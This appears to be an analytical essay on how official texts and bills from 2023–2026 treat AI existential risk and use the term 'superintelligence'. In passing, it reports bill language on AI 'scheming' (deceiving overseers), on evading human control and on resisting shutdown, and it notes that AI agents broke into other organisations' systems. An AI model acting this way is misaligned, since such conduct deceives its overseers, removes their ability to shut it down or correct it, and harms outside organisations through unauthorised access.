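In the usual picture, a superintelligent system does something sudden and enormous, and humanity either dies or never recovers. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is an example. The philosopher Toby Ord built this picture into his idea of an existential catastrophe, which he described as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad.

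In the accumulative alternative, many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and leaks of private data, gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. None of these harms alone would end civilisation, but damage in one area makes the others worse, until society is so fragile that a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which it can't recover. On this account, the last shock need not come from AI, and no machine has to be superintelligent.

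If this is right, a government that fights discrimination and disinformation is also reducing existential risk. To show how unusual that idea is, Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN after leaving Google that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had earlier made a related argument, that existing kinds of AI could affect the known sources of existential risk.

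The theory gives no way to tell how close the danger is. Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" beyond which recovery fails, but leaves setting them to other work. Societies have survived wars and depressions, so accumulated damage does not by itself show that collapse will follow. AlgorithmWatch suggests that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave societies unable to deal with existential threats, and calls this about as plausible as misaligned AI. It also admits that the argument about neglected causes needs empirical research.

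Two official texts of 2023 did include gradual harm, though neither was government policy. The UK government's discussion paper described people slowly handing over control, and Annex A included a scenario of dependence on AI.

The thresholds that became rules are poorly suited to accumulated harm. A developer tests one model before release, but this harm comes from many models that millions of people use for years. A small model that nearly every employer uses could do more of this damage than a very large model with few customers. Recital 110 seems to allow for this, since it describes systemic risks as growing with a model's "reach" as well as its capabilities.

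More recent work shows that a text about frontier AI can include slow harm. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report has a category for "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" and finds that their effects build up in employment and education. It recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment for these risks, and recommends tests with preset thresholds only for harms that might be widespread and difficult to reverse.

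### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Much of the argument over present harms depends on the claim that people who hear about extinction risk will care less about bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on individuals in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 different people taking part. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

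Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

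The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
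| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

People who read the existential headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines did not reliably lower readers' concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it slightly. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

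Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the distraction claim. After correction for the large number of tests, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the same effect in the larger third study and did not find it. The figures for that study imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

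Five headlines in a survey are far less exposure than months of news coverage, and the study cannot show what repeated exposure would do. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

A person can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a government minister who devotes an hour or a million pounds to one cannot devote it to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Settling the question would require tracking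 budgets, staff and parliamentary time over several years.

The available evidence on public policy gives the distraction claim little support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assessed the claim premise by premise and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk increased. In the same period, the EU completed its rules on AI in lending and exams. Britain's institute stopped focusing on bias, but only in 2025, and the government's announcement of the change was about security rather than extinction.

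## What does "superintelligence" mean in the official texts that use it again?

In September 2026, American politicians used "superintelligence" in two incompatible ways. On the 23rd, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would send people to prison for building it. They meant something fairly close to Bostrom's definition, an intellect far beyond the best human performance. On the 29th, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word for all AI, which includes spam filters. The executive branch writes its term as "Super Intelligence" or "SI", so the two senses are fairly easy to tell apart in writing, but not in speech.

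### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

The older sense had returned a year earlier in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of these characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

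- It can work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that get round human control, with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This definition requires much less ability than Bostrom's, because a system only has to match people. But a system that could not alter itself would not qualify, however capable it was. The last characteristic brings back the self-improvement in Asilomar principle 22 but leaves out rapid growth.

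The developers' duties apply to any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's revoked order, whether or not the system meets this definition. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Any developer that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no minimum test result, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

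The testers would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, or "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge of it. The definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, taken literally, would cover a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French.

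Hawley and Blumenthal use the older words in the tasks they give the government. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or "pose existential threats to humanity". It would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The Obama White House had also wanted officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI, but the senators would add compulsory access to the models and a plan for responding to what officials find.

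The bill has made no visible progress. The latest action listed on LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the bill's referral to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

Sanders first brought the word "superintelligence" into a bill by quoting the Future of Life Institute. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The findings in a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) repeat the institute's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The quotation helps justify the moratorium, which covers the construction of data centres rather than the development of superintelligence.

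The September bill would ban superintelligence directly, so its definition of the term matters. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold for what counts as superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary from early September, than in their press release of 23 September. The Orlando Advocate reprints the press release in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

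| Definition | Ability compared with people | Range | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Greatly exceeds the best | Almost every domain | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | *And* autonomy and possible self-modification |
| Sanders–Casar, early September | Matches or exceeds | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | *Or* ability to disempower humanity |
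| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Exceeds | "Most domains" | *Or* ability to "destroy or disempower humanity" |

One could argue that models already on sale in September 2026 matched people across a broad range of tasks, but it is harder to argue that they exceeded people across most domains. Neither summary specifies whether "human" performance means that of an average person or of the best specialist, which is a serious gap in a definition that could determine whether someone goes to prison.

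Because of the "or", the definition also covers narrow systems. A program that only designed unstoppable pathogens would count as superintelligence if it could destroy humanity, although Bostrom's definition would exclude it. Sanders and Casar used both ability and danger in their definition, whereas British officials had to choose between them when they defined frontier AI.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, whereas governments in 2023 had not addressed whether anyone should build it. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval before release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the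 penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The State Department would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

The bill's more practical provisions resemble the 2023 lists of dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from an American law firm, adds speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut them down. The firm calls these the bill's definition of superintelligence, but they don't match the sponsors'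 wording and are more likely to be precursors. Several of them were on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list. Inspectors enforcing the ban would therefore spend much of their time running tests that already exist.

Some people who shared the worry did not support the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said some people in the industry opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That objection has some force, since a pause in one country could let another take the lead, and the bill's commitment to seek agreements would not guarantee that any other country signed one.

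The bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won majorities for the Congress that begins in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump can veto it. Crowell & Moring also expects Representative Ro Khanna to introduce a bill prohibiting models capable of "recursive self-improvement", another phrase from Asilomar, until federal safeguards exist.

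### Executive Order 14434

Trump announced the new name to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. They meant different things by the word, since Trump had just told his audience that he meant AI. Casar still had a point, because a president who won't rein in any AI won't rein in the most dangerous kind.

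A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to change old regulations and contracts. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order places no duty on companies or private citizens and that there is no penalty for ignoring it.

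The order's reasons are all about the technology's promise. It states that current systems far exceed what people imagined when "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that they "amplify human ingenuity" instead of merely imitating it (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Trump gave a simpler reason at the UN, complaining that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The newspaper also reports that he wanted to improve public opinion of AI, a reason the order doesn't mention.

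If that was the aim, it had not worked by October. In a poll that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) cites, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Trump adopted the word because it sounded impressive, although Bostrom had preferred it in 2014 as the sober term.

For now, the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". A chess program therefore counts as Super Intelligence under the order, although Bostrom considered it far short of superintelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the order changes what officials call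 the technology but not which technologies federal law covers.

This definition may be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose legislation with a new federal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's advanced systems. Kratsios also had to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. Only Congress could enact a new definition. If it covered only the most capable systems, the official term would move somewhat closer to its older meaning, but agencies would need another term for simpler systems such as spam filters.

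The 60 days ended on 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by then, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered one to the president. The order does not require the White House to publish the draft.

On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote on social media that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, and that a binding rule would probably need a formal procedure and might violate freedom of speech. In October, Trump had written that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but neither post changed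 anyone's legal duties.

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a one-page agreement with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the agreement's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The title combines the older term "super intelligence" with the newer "frontier", but the commitments are almost entirely in the newer vocabulary. They apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and without the title they could easily be mistaken for a text from 2023.

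The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The table compares the dangers in the Accord with those in the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House.

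| Danger | White House commitments, July 2023 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threats | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Self-replication | Yes | No |
| Alignment | No | Yes |
| Hacking that nobody intended | No | Yes |
| Extinction | No | No |

To address the last danger that the Accord adds, the companies promised to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects the push for stronger oversight with these incidents. The Accord therefore includes the older worry about loss of control,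 but expresses it in a technical clause about computer access rather than in the words "Super Intelligence".

The Accord sets no compute or capability threshold, and nothing in it would require a company to stop. Business Standard notes that it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" could approve weak controls that work as the company designed them. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, which might fix this, though Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

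The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but the text only suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Arnold & Porter thinks a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out might still face a claim for deceptive practices. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

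### The dialogue with China

Between the UN speech and the order, Trump tried to spread his term internationally. After his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet on 25 September stating that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

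That account comes from an American fact sheet, which can't show what the other government will call the technology in its own documents. Trump's term covers AI in general, and Berkowitz describes the talks simply as a dialogue on artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't mean that the two rival powers had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the older sense.

The incident channel left more important questions open. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported on the leaders' November meeting in China without mentioning any progress on these questions.

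Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, so the only source is an oral account from one side, and "take part" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders discussed a subject that the official texts of 2023 had mostly avoided, and one that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. That can happen with quite ordinary software.

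### Counting words and reading duties

In American official texts, the only duties concerned with superintelligence in the older sense are in bills that Congress has not passed. Executive Order 14434 regulates vocabulary, and the Accord is about monitoring and audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has announced that it is changing its communications to say "super intelligence", and other agencies have to do the same. Because even routine pages about office software will then use the term, a researcher who only counted words would wrongly conclude that the concerns of 2017 had returned in force by the end of 2026.

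A simple way to tell the two senses apart is to replace "superintelligence" with "artificial intelligence" and see whether the meaning changes. "White House Accord on Artificial Intelligence" would describe the same agreement, so the title uses the new sense. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the older sense, because a ban on artificial intelligence would be a very different law from a ban on artificial superintelligence. The test is useful for articles that use both senses, such as VOA's. It reports Trump's opposition to any control of "superintelligence" on the same page as a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans.

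The test fails on the order's opening, where Trump writes that today's systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "artificial intelligence" would make the sentence contradict itself, so the term must mean something beyond AI here, although the order defines it as AI two sections later.

Reading only the developers' duties can also mislead. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, those duties begin at 10^26 operations and consist of testing and disclosure, much as they might have in 2023. But the bill also instructs the government to prepare options for preventing superintelligence, which places no duty on any company.
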